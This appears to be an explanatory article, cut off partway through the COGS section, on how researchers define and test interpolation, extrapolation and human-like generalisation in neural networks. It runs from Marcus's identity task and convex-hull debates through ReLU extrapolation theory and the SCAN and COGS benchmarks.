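# Extrapolation or interpolation: how researchers test whether machine learning systems generalise as people do

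## What interpolation, extrapolation and human-like generalisation mean

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained system's ability to answer correctly on cases that were not in its training data. Researchers commonly divide it into interpolation, where the new cases lie among the training examples, and extrapolation, where they lie outside them. The difference matters in practice because a system that does well only on cases resembling its training examples may fail when the cases change. People often seem to generalise beyond such cases. For example, an English speaker who hears the invented verb *blicket* can form *blicketing* at once. Psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether neural networks can do the same, and the question is hard to settle partly because "among" and "outside" have several meanings.

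### How a network learns and how researchers test it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, which passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by the weights on their connections, adds them up and sends on a result. Training usually starts with random weights. An algorithm called back-propagation then compares the network's output with the right answer for each training example and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

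A good fit to the training examples is little evidence that a model will generalise. In an exercise in *Fundamentals of ML* (2025), part of Deep Learning with Python, François Chollet and Matthew Watson have the reader shuffle the labels on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so that the labels have nothing to do with the pictures. The network still fits the training examples, but its performance on new pictures never improves. Researchers therefore hold back a test set, which the model isn't trained on. They also have to avoid using it to make design decisions, because repeatedly tuning a model to raise its score on the same examples leaks information about them into the model. A more direct fault is contamination, where the training data contains the test problems or near copies of them.

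For current language models, "outside the training examples" may mean outside the pretraining text or outside the examples in the prompt. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. After pretraining, the model is capable of in-context learning, which means it can pick up a task from a few worked examples in a user's prompt, with no change to its weights. A case can easily fall outside the prompt examples but not the pretraining text, or the reverse.

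### The identity task

One small experiment comes up in much of the dispute. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained small networks to copy strings of ten binary digits. A network that saw all 1,024 strings learned to copy them all. Another, which saw only strings ending in 0 (the even numbers in binary), returned nine 1s and a 0 when given ten 1s. Marcus varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units (those between input and output), the number of hidden layers and the order of the examples, but the network still did not copy the odd numbers.

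Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, reduced the task to four digits and four training strings. The network must return each string unchanged: 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000. The test string is 1111. The people Marcus asked answered 1111, but the network generally answers 1110.

The arithmetic of back-propagation explains why. At each training step, the weight running from a unit $a$ to an output unit $j$ changes by

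$$\Delta w = \eta \,(t_j - o_j)\, o_j (1 - o_j)\, x_a$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t_j$ is the correct value for that output, $o_j$ is the value the network produced (between 0 and 1), and $x_a$ is the activation of the sending unit. For the last output the correct value is 0 in every training example, so $t_j - o_j$ is always negative. Each step pushes that output further down, whatever the other digits are.

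The formula also contains no term for any other output, so even if the first three outputs have learned to copy perfectly, that does not directly help the fourth. The outputs affect one another a little through the hidden units they share, but the fourth still has to learn its own weights from those units, and all its targets are zeros.

The last input is 0 throughout training. The weights leaving an input unit change in proportion to its activation, so this unit's weights stay at their random starting values. When the input is 1 at test, it sends an arbitrary signal into a network that has learned to keep its last output at 0.

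Extra layers do not remove the problem. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) gave a proof that covers feedforward networks, in which signals run only from input to output, with any number of hidden layers. Brugiapaglia and colleagues put the argument in terms of two-letter words in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020). Let every word in the training set $D$ be a doubled letter, such as AA or BB, with no Y or Z anywhere. Let $\tau$ be the operation that swaps Y and Z in second position. It turns YY into YZ and leaves $D$ as it was. If the learner $L$ is indifferent to the swap, meaning that $L(\tau(D), \tau(w)) = L(D, w)$ for a word $w$, then

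$$L(D, YY) = L(\tau(D), \tau(YY)) = L(D, YZ).$$

Such a learner must rate YY and YZ alike, so it cannot have learned the rule "same letter twice" for letters it never saw. This conclusion relies on the indifference condition, and whether a network meets that condition depends on the training procedure and on how the designer codes the letters.

### Why both answers fit

Marcus added that the network is not wrong in any absolute sense, because "copy every digit" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" give identical results on all four training strings. In his decimal version, 2 goes to 2, 4 to 4, 6 to 6 and 8 to 8, and the question is where 7 goes. Most people would say 7, but a rule that leaves even numbers alone and subtracts 1 from odd ones gives 6. The network's rule does the same in binary, turning 1111 (15) into 1110 (14).

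These two candidates are among $16^{12}$ functions, about 281 trillion, that fit the data perfectly. The training set settles the output for only four of the 16 four-digit strings, and each of the other 12 could go to any of 16 outputs. One of these functions writes the third digit in first place, which fits the data because the first and third digits are the same in every training string.

Finite data never determine how a pattern continues, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. In *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues (2019) point out that when inputs vary continuously, infinitely many predictors agree with the true function throughout the region of the training data but differ beyond it. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) therefore treats extrapolation as an ill-posed problem until someone adds assumptions about how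 new cases relate to old ones.

Every learner has an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data. An extrapolation test has a "right" answer only because the tester prefers a certain rule, so the test also measures whether the learner shares that preference. A learner may answer wrongly because it found no rule or because it settled on a different one.

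A right answer can also mislead. Marcus describes a network with a single input unit, whose activation is the number itself, joined by one weight to a single output unit. Training it on even numbers brings the weight to 1, so it then outputs 15 when given 15. But this network can represent only straight-line functions, so it could never learn arbitrary pairings like those in a phone book. It passes the identity test because its design allows almost no other way to fit the data.

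### The meanings of "outside"

Marcus counted a new case as inside what he called the training space if each of its feature values appeared somewhere in training. The string 0110 is inside, even though it was not a training example, but 1111 is outside because no training string ended in 1. Dubois and colleagues apply the same idea to numerical features, and count a case as extrapolation if at least one feature is larger or smaller than it ever was in training. Geometrically, the training ranges form a box, and any case outside it is extrapolation.

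The convex hull, a tighter boundary, is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. Krueger and colleagues adopted it in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). They said they could find no existing definition in the machine learning literature, though Dubois and colleagues had published theirs the year before, which suggests that people had been using the word loosely. The hull always fits inside the box, and the string 0110 is inside the box but outside the hull. The first and third digits agree in all four training strings, and therefore in every blend of those strings, but they differ in 0110.

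Every unseen binary string lies outside the convex hull of the others, just as one corner of a cube lies outside any shape stretched between the other corners. By this definition, even the easiest new string requires extrapolation. Krueger and colleagues note that ordinary test cases also tend to fall outside the hull when data vary in many dimensions.

Extrapolation can also be defined in terms of the training distribution, which gives the probability of each kind of training example. The distribution's support is the set of inputs with non-zero probability. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* defines extrapolation as predicting the answer for an input outside the support. The common label "out-of-distribution" is broader. It applies to any test drawn from a different distribution than the training examples, even if the only difference is that rare cases become common.

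Suppose that the source produces all the even four-digit numbers and no odd ones, and that the network trained on the four strings above. The same number then changes status with the definition and with the coding:

| Test case | Range of each feature | Convex hull | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0110, coded as four digits | inside | outside | inside |
| 6, coded as one number | inside | inside | inside |
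| 0111, coded as four digits | outside | outside | outside |
| 7, coded as one number | inside | inside | outside |

Mixing up these senses affects applied work. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) examined tests that withhold some category of material from training, and found that most of them were not hard for the models. The study then used a low-dimensional map of the materials' features to estimate how densely the training data covered the region around each test case. In one supposedly out-of-distribution test, 92% of the cases lay within the region that the training data covered, so the test mostly measured interpolation. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) also ties interpolation to regions where training data are dense and extrapolation to points far from them. Researchers can estimate density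 from a sample, but they still have to choose the features and decide how sparse the data must be for a prediction to count as extrapolation.

Chollet prefers to define interpolation in terms of a "latent manifold", a smooth, lower-dimensional surface on which natural data are supposed to lie. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, and almost none of the possible pictures looks like a digit. Those that do form a connected family, in which one digit can morph into another through a series of digit-like shapes. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, deep learning generalises by interpolating along such a surface. Interpolation in this sense differs from interpolation within the convex hull of the training data. The pixel-by-pixel average of two handwritten training digits lies inside the hull, but it usually doesn't look like a digit and so lies off the manifold.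 A newly written 7 often lies on the manifold but outside the hull. Freeborn (2026) concludes in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that most predictions by deep networks are extrapolation with respect to the hull and close to interpolation on the manifold. Researchers cannot see the manifold directly, so unless they estimate it before the test, they can too easily decide afterwards that every success was on the manifold and every failure off it.

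The remaining sense is systematic, or compositional, generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts by the same rule as the old ones. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) addresses a related numerical problem, in which the training data lie along separate axes and the model must predict combinations it has not seen. A combination can lie outside the hull of the training data even when each of its values is familiar.

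In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), the linguist Jeff Elman separated new uses of known inputs from wholly new features. He thought the interesting question was whether networks could handle the first, and that Marcus had asked about the second. Elman trained a network to predict the next word in sentences where "boy" never appeared as a direct object. After 10,000 training trials, it still predicted "boy" as a possible continuation of "the girl talks to", because "boy" had shared other contexts with words such as "Sue" and "Bob". Marcus replied that this did not answer his objection, because Elman's network had to place a word in a known category, whereas copying requires a different output for every new input.

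Statisticians also use "interpolation" to mean fitting the training data exactly, regardless of where the test cases lie. The "interpolation threshold" that Freeborn describes is the model size at which training error first reaches zero.

### What "human-like" adds

A network might extrapolate and still not generalise as people do, because people often need very few examples. In an experiment that Marcus reports, seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to three-word sequences with a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga". They then looked longer when sequences of entirely new words broke the pattern. The evidence about how people perform on the identity task is weaker, since Marcus describes his questioning of adults as informal and gives no numbers.

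Human-like generalisation also means choosing the rule that people prefer. In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021), Mitchell and Bowers attribute the gap between people and networks on the identity task to their different biases. Copying the input is an obvious rule to people because each position in the input clearly corresponds to one in the output, and they point out that tasks can be designed without that correspondence.

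Researchers disagree about where people get such preferences. Elman objected that infants bring far richer experience to an experiment than a network does, so a stimulus that is new within the experiment can be familiar from outside it. An adult, for example, has certainly seen numbers that end in 1. Marcus tried to meet this objection by first training a network to copy all strings, including odd ones, and then training it to reverse strings using only even numbers. It still failed to reverse the odd ones. Its failure therefore wasn't simply due to never having seen a 1 as the last digit, but one extra task gives a network far less experience than a person gains in childhood.

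The imbalance may be reversed for today's language models. Their pretraining text contains many examples of copying and many binary numbers that end in 1, and it probably includes discussions of Marcus's puzzle. A correct answer from such a model would therefore be weak evidence of extrapolation.

Finally, a human-like learner should make the kinds of errors people make, and people do not always extend a rule to every case it could cover. Marcus cites an experiment by Ghahramani, Wolpert and Jordan (1996) in which people pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the experimenters secretly altered the feedback at one or two locations. The participants adjusted their aim near those locations, but the adjustment shrank rapidly with distance. A network that applied the same correction across the whole screen would have generalised further than the participants did, so its behaviour would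 have been less human-like.

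## What mathematics proves about networks outside their training data

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which no test can do, but it holds only for networks and data that meet its assumptions. Researchers on both sides of the debate have therefore used theorems. Some have used one about convex hulls to argue that neural networks extrapolate all the time.

### The convex hull dispute

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used the convex hull to separate interpolation from extrapolation. They relied on a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points scattered evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As Balestriero and colleagues state it, when $d$ is large, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones if

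$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and almost certainly falls outside if $N$ is below that threshold. For 100 dimensions the threshold is $2^{50}/100$, or about 11 trillion examples.

The number of training examples needed is far larger. Bárány and Füredi's threshold marks where at least one of the $N$ points is likely to fall inside the hull of the others, which is much easier than getting a particular new point inside the hull. In 100 dimensions, half of a ball's volume lies in an outer shell whose thickness is 0.7% of the radius. A flat cut through a point in that shell, at right angles to the radius, slices off a cap with less than one part in $10^{93}$ of the volume. The point is outside the hull unless a training example lands in the cap. Half of all new points would therefore stay outside until $N$ came near $10^{93}$, so correcting the theorem strengthens the conclusion.

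Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, which do not fill a ball evenly, using MNIST and two collections of photographs, CIFAR and ImageNet. They reduced the number of pixels by taking either a central patch or a shrunken copy of each picture. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of pixels grew, and became negligible well before the full picture. They then used ResNet-18, a standard image network, to turn each picture into 512 features. With 10 features chosen at random, at least 90% of test images lay inside the hull, but with 30 the share was 14% for MNIST, 1% for ImageNet and zero for CIFAR.

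Even if data lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface, as Chollet suggests, new points can fall outside the convex hull of the training data, so predicting them is not interpolation in this sense. Balestriero and colleagues showed this with data generated along a one-dimensional curve that wound through many dimensions. The chance that a new point fell inside the hull depended on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the whole curve.

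Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometry but objected to the choice of coordinates. If two training examples lie on an arc, a test point between them on the arc falls outside their hull, which is the straight line segment joining them, even though it is between them when position is measured along the arc. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer, then compressed those units' activations with an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. A middle layer of four or eight units preserved the original network's accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

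With 16 numbers in the network's middle layer, about half of the test images fell inside the convex hull of the training data, so it was possible to test whether being inside mattered. Distance to the nearest training example predicted accuracy much better than being inside the hull did. Images far from any training example were more prone to error even inside the hull, and images close to one tended to be classified correctly even outside it. The pattern failed for some distance measures in one group of networks, which classified CIFAR-10 poorly in any case.

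Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, reported that every test image lay outside the hull in the 64-dimensional last hidden layer of a trained network. This is consistent with Bonnasse-Gahot's result, which concerned hulls in the compressed space rather than in the layer itself. Yousefzadeh and Mollick also moved each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest point of the training hull. A network that classified more than 90% of the original images correctly classified only 33% of the moved images correctly, so by the hull definition it was much better at extrapolation than at interpolation.

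A point inside the convex hull of the training data is a weighted average of training examples, but this determines the correct output only if the target function is linear in the chosen coordinates. Falling outside the hull is a useful warning when the coordinates are few and meaningful, such as temperature and pressure in a laboratory. For images, whether a point is inside the hull depends mostly on how many coordinates the researcher uses, and it can't show whether a network has learned a rule.

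### Straight lines outside the data

It is more informative to work out what a network will output far from its data. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on their input when it is positive and output 0 otherwise. Suppose the network's input moves away from the origin along a ray, so that $x = tv$ for a fixed direction $v$ and a growing $t$. A unit in the first hidden layer receives $t(w \cdot v) + b$, where $w$ holds its weights and $b$ is a constant called the bias. This quantity changes sign at most once as $t$ grows. After the last sign change in the layer, each unit's output is either always 0 or a linear function of $t$, so any weighted sum of the outputs is also linear in $t$. The same reasoning then applies to the next layer.

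A network with three hidden units can match $x^2$ exactly at 0, 1, 2 and 3:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

| $x$ | $x^2$ | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 10 | 100 | 44 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 494 |

Between 0 and 3 the error never exceeds 0.25. Beyond 2 all three units are on, and the output rises by 5 for each step of 1. Adding enough units that switch on between 0 and 3 would make the fit there arbitrarily close, but the final slope would only approach 6, the slope of $x^2$ at 3, and the prediction for 10 would only approach 51. For negative inputs all three units are off, so the network returns 0.

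This argument leaves open how far out the last switch might be. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that the output soon becomes nearly linear for ReLU networks with two layers of weights in the "neural tangent kernel regime". In this idealisation, the network is infinitely wide and trained in infinitesimal steps. The gap between the slope at distance $t$ and the final slope shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by $t$. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in their predictions along rays outside the training range. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but with suitable settings they did extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every ray.

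A network can extrapolate wrongly even when the target function is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that, in the same idealised setting, the network converges to the correct linear function everywhere if the training distribution's support includes a connected region that reaches in every direction from the origin. In $d$ dimensions, $2d$ well-chosen examples are enough, one on each side of the origin along each axis. Ordinary linear regression needs only $d$. The network needs more because a ReLU unit can bend at the origin. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals $x$ for all positive numbers but not for negative ones. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one feature stayed constant in training or when some features took only one sign.

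The identity task has the same gap. Copying is a linear function, but the last digit is always 0 in training, so the data never vary in that direction. The theorem identifies what was missing from the data, but it does not prove that Marcus's networks had to fail, since it gives only a sufficient condition and those networks used a different kind of unit. Xu and colleagues give a more familiar example of such a gap, a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

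### Building the right operation into the network

Some graph neural networks had nevertheless extrapolated well on problems that are far from linear, such as finding shortest paths. These networks operate on nodes joined by edges, like towns joined by roads. They keep a list of numbers for each node and update it in rounds. In each round, for each node, they apply the same small network to the numbers of each of its neighbours and combine the results, usually by adding them.

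The Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths has the same form. If $d_k(u)$ is the shortest distance from the start to node $u$ in at most $k$ steps, and $w(v,u)$ is the length of the road from $v$ to $u$, then

$$d_k(u) = \min_v \,\big[\, d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u) \,\big]$$

where $v$ runs over the neighbours of $u$. Suppose one neighbour is 3 from the start and 4 from $u$, and another is 5 from the start and 1 from $u$. The answer is the smaller of 7 and 6. In a network that combines its neighbours' results by taking the minimum, the small shared network only has to learn addition. Addition is linear, so what it learns can carry over to roads longer than any in training. In a network that combines them by adding, the shared network has to learn something nonlinear, and its output straightens out beyond the training range.

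Xu and colleagues call this match between network and algorithm "linear algorithmic alignment". They tested it on graphs with new sizes and structures and on edge lengths outside the training range. Networks that took minimums had much lower errors than networks that took sums, although the choice made less difference inside the training range. Their proof covers a simpler task, finding the largest number of edges at any node, and it requires varied training graphs. Training only on rings doesn't meet this requirement, because every node in a ring has two edges.

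The researchers also trained graph networks to predict how bodies move under gravity. The networks predicted motion poorly for unfamiliar masses and distances until the researchers replaced the blank edge features with terms from the formula for gravitational attraction. The network could have computed these terms itself. In both the gravity and the shortest-path tests, people supplied the difficult nonlinear step, so the results are evidence that a network can apply an operation beyond its training data, but not that it can discover the operation.

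In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) reached a similar conclusion about functions that repeat, such as a sine wave. They proved that ReLU networks of any fixed size become linear along every ray, while networks of tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, become constant. Neither kind can follow a wave forever, however much data it is trained on. They proposed a unit called Snake, which outputs $x + \sin^2 x$, and proved that a wide enough Snake network can match any well-behaved periodic function over the whole number line. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right weights. In one experiment, the trained network continued a sine wave at the right frequency but with a slightly wrong amplitude.

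### Drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on altered or unfamiliar inputs, including rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. The more easily a simple classifier could tell the test data from the training data, the closer the network's predictions came to a single constant, which was roughly the best answer a network could give if it had to ignore its input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that would be a probability of 10% for each.

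Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. In those layers, unfamiliar inputs produced activations that overlapped less with the directions the weights respond to, so the signal shrank from layer to layer. The remaining output came mostly from the biases, which do not depend on the input and which alone gave nearly the best constant answer. Exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to fool a network.

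This drift is compatible with the straight-line results because the two concern different ways of leaving the training data. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by ten, so scaling up an input makes a classifier more confident. A sketch or a noisy photograph is not scaled up in this way, because its pixels stay within the usual range. The theory in Kang and colleagues' paper also assumes inputs of limited size.

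The constant can be useful. Kang and colleagues trained some networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain, and a network that moves towards that policy on unfamiliar inputs abstains more often. But this is not extrapolation in the sense of applying a learned rule to a new case.

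### Assumptions that make extrapolation possible

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible target, so each positive result needs assumptions. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions on the support of the training distribution and on the network's architecture that together are sufficient for compositional generalisation.

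An additive example illustrates why both kinds of condition matter. Let the output be $f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b)$, and let the training data cover every value of $a$ with $b = 0$ and every value of $b$ with $a = 0$. Every other combination then follows from

$$f(a,b) = f(a,0) + f(0,b) - f(0,0)$$

If the true function $f(a,b)$ adds separate contributions from $a$ and $b$, and $f(0,0) = 2$, $f(3,0) = 5$ and $f(0,4) = 10$, then $f(3,4) = 13$. The learner gets this right only if its architecture adds the contributions. If the true function also contained the term $ab$, the training data would be the same, because $ab$ is 0 whenever $a$ or $b$ is 0, but the right answer would be 25.

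The training support matters just as much. If $a$ and $b$ had always been equal in training, the learner would have seen every value of each, but only the total $g(a) + h(a)$, so the data would not determine how much each part contributed. Mathematicians call a condition that removes such ambiguity an identifiability condition. Seeing every value of $a$ and $b$ does not meet it, so a fair test of composition has to consider which combinations the training data include.

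Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, used noise to learn about a function outside the training range. Regression usually assumes $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is added to the function's output. Shen and Meinshausen consider $Y = f(X + \eta)$, where the noise $\eta$ is added to the input. Suppose $f$ is increasing, training inputs run from 0 to 10, and $\eta$ is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. The highest responses at $X = 10$ then approach $f(12)$, so they reveal part of the function beyond the training range.

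Least-squares regression estimates only the average response at each input, so it discards this information. Engression fits the whole distribution of responses, and Shen and Meinshausen proved that it can extrapolate under assumptions such as a steadily rising or falling function. The data in this example still contain nothing about inputs above 12. If the noise is actually added to the function's output, the spread of responses at the edge of the data does not show how the function behaves beyond it. Shen and Meinshausen consider noise in the input a suitable model for many real situations, but users have to judge whether it suits each case.

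Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, adapted these ideas to text. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the preceding ones, called the prefix. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of prefixes in the training data. The paper defines the extrapolation uncertainty of a class of models as

$$U(\delta) = \sup_{x'} \; \sup_{P,\,Q} \; \mathrm{TV}_{x'}(P, Q)$$

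where $x'$ ranges over prefixes within distance $\delta$ of $\mathcal{X}$, and $P$ and $Q$ over pairs of models that agree on every prefix in $\mathcal{X}$. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when two models give the same next-token probabilities to 1 when their predictions have nothing in common. $U(\delta)$ is thus the worst disagreement, near the training data, between models that the training data cannot tell apart. The class is "extrapolable" if $U(\delta)$ is always 0. This makes the underdetermination problem of the identity task precise.

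The proposed method randomly alters each prefix, for instance by inserting synonyms, during both training and use. $U(\delta)$ is 0 if every unseen prefix has the same distribution of altered versions as some training prefix. The paper states that perturbation "transforms an extrapolation task into an interpolation task".

Agreement does not imply correctness. A perturbation that replaced every prefix with the same random text would fully satisfy the condition, but the model would then ignore what the user wrote. Milder perturbations have the same weakness. If they make "the capital of France is" indistinguishable from "the capital of Latvia is", the model has to give both the same continuation. Another of the theorems bounds how much perturbation reduces the uncertainty. When all ten tokens of a prefix can be randomly replaced, the bound guarantees an improvement only if each token has more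 than a 95% chance of being replaced.

The experiments are small but more encouraging than that bound. Cen and colleagues trained three older models, the largest with 1.3 billion weights, on a small collection of Wikipedia text. On other kinds of text, perturbation gave the best score in nearly every comparison, though by a small margin on one of the two measures. In a follow-up by Cen, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM*, the model learns its own perturbations. The paper's theorems concern whether the estimated weights approach the best ones as data accumulate, not whether the model answers correctly outside the training support.

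### Learning a rule and its exceptions

People both memorise and learn rules, though much of the debate treats the two as alternatives. An English speaker forms "jumped" by rule but has to remember "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a simple setting that requires both. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers with a label of $+1$ or $-1$. The label is usually the sign of a fixed weighted sum of those numbers, which is the rule. With probability $\varepsilon$ it is instead set by a coin flip, and these random labels are the facts. The learner isn't told which labels are which, and it has to recall the facts and apply the rule to new inputs.

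The new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so this is not extrapolation beyond the support. The model bears on a narrower question, whether memorising gets in the way of learning a rule. For a linear classifier it does, and no setting gives low error on both. Farné and colleagues found that kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training input, can manage both. Its behaviour in their model depends only on two numbers, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_\star$, so a simple measure of similarity can stand in for many others:

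$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

Here $\rho$ is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In 10,000 dimensions, two unrelated inputs typically have a $\rho$ of magnitude about 0.01, so $\rho^2$ is about 0.0001. The second term therefore has little effect unless the input is one from the training set, so it can store the training labels while the first term represents the rule.

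With the right balance between the two terms, one version of the method recalls every fact and also learns the rule as well as it can. In an example with 10% facts and about 2.2 training inputs per dimension, its error on new inputs was 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible learner. The gap widens with more data, because cutting the error to a tenth eventually takes this method 100 times as many examples, and the best possible learner only ten times as many. Farné and colleagues derived their equations with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is usually accurate but is not in itself a rigorous proof.

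They also trained neural networks on 6,144 photographs, in which cats and dogs had their correct labels and 1,228 cars had random ones. They then froze the features each network had learned and refitted only its last layer, varying how strongly they penalised large weights. For a four-layer network, the version that did best on new cats and dogs still gave every car its assigned label. A model that has memorised some of its training data may therefore still have learned a rule for the rest.

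*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* extends this work by analysing transitive inference (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) when one pair breaks the pattern. Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* extends it by studying when a simplified version of the network behind most language models can store rare facts exactly and still apply the rule as well as possible.

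### What the proofs leave open for large models

Several of these results assume that the network's features are fixed, but large models learn theirs. In the neural tangent kernel regime, features barely change during training, and in Farné and colleagues' solvable model they do not change at all. The photograph experiment suggests that learned features can make a large difference, but Farné and colleagues do not explain how training produces them.

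The results about rays are also hard to apply to text. A language model has a fixed vocabulary and a fixed list of numbers for each token, so no prompt can move a token's input ever further from the origin. Prompts are new because of their length or how they combine and order tokens. A separate theory covers length, while the support conditions are relevant to combinations. To check those conditions, researchers would need to know which combinations the pretraining text contains and which features the model uses to represent them.

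Whether a correct answer counts as interpolation or extrapolation can also depend on which representation the researcher measures, as it did in the convex hull dispute. Xu and colleagues suggest that pretraining may help partly by giving unfamiliar inputs internal representations similar to those of familiar ones. A prompt could then lie outside the training support as text but close to training examples in a hidden layer.

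Most of the positive theorems give sufficient conditions, so a model that doesn't meet them may still extrapolate. Others, like the one for Snake, show only that good weights exist. None of them establishes which rule a large language model will learn from the many that fit its training text.

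## Experiments that withhold combinations of familiar parts

To find out which rule a network learns, researchers can train it from scratch on examples they have written, leaving out a whole class of combinations, and then test it on that class. They call this a held-out split. The network sees no other data, so the researchers know exactly what is new to it.

The test concerns systematic generalisation only if the network has already met every part. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, express the conditions in terms of the primitives $\mathcal{P}$ (such as words), the rules $\mathcal{R}$ for combining them, and the types of combination $\mathcal{C}$:

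$$\mathcal{C}_{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{C}_{\text{test}} = \emptyset, \qquad \mathcal{P}_{\text{test}} \subseteq \mathcal{P}_{\text{train}}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{test}} \subseteq \mathcal{R}_{\text{train}}$$

The training data contain every primitive and rule used in the test, but none of the types of combination being tested. Each test case therefore lies outside the support of the training distribution.

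### SCAN and the verb "jump"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a miniature language of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions, so "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network, a type that reads its input one word at a time.

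Trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best design translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. A network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% right. In another split, the training data contained "jump" only as a command by itself, along with all the commands for other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". The test consisted of the longer commands containing "jump", and the best design got 1.2% of them right.

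The same experiment with "turn left" as the isolated command gave 90.3% accuracy. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the training outputs, where LTURN appears in the translations of many other commands, such as "walk left", but JUMP appears only as the translation of "jump". As a result, the network represented "jump" differently from every other verb. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, "run" and "look" scored 0.73, while "jump" and its closest training command scored 0.15.

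As in the identity task, the training data fit more than one rule, including one under which "jump" never combines with other words. Lake and Baroni accepted that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some longer "jump" commands to the training data. With eight different commands added, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. They had expected a learner that applies a rule to get either all of the commands right or none, so they took this gradual rise as evidence that the network was not applying a rule.

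The errors on "turn left" support their reading. In a typical run, the network made 45 mistakes, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". It's hard to see how a learner that knew the rule for "and" could make that mistake.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) responded directly to Lake and Baroni, arguing that success on SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni also revised the test, with Loula. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), their new splits rearranged words that were all familiar from other combinations, as in "jump around right". They found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation, but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

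### COGS: new words in old structures, and new structures

SCAN covers very little of English grammar. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, asked networks to translate English sentences into logical forms. "A cat smiled" becomes

$$\text{cat}(x_1)\ \text{AND}\ \text{smile.agent}(x_2, x_1)$$

which means that there is a cat, $x_1$, and a smiling event, $x_2$, whose agent is the cat. The subscripts give each word's position in the sentence, counting from 0. The training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps, and the held-out set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of gap. Where a gap concerns a particular word, the network often gets a single example to generalise from. "Hedgehog", for instance, appears in training once, as a subject, and the test uses it as an object.

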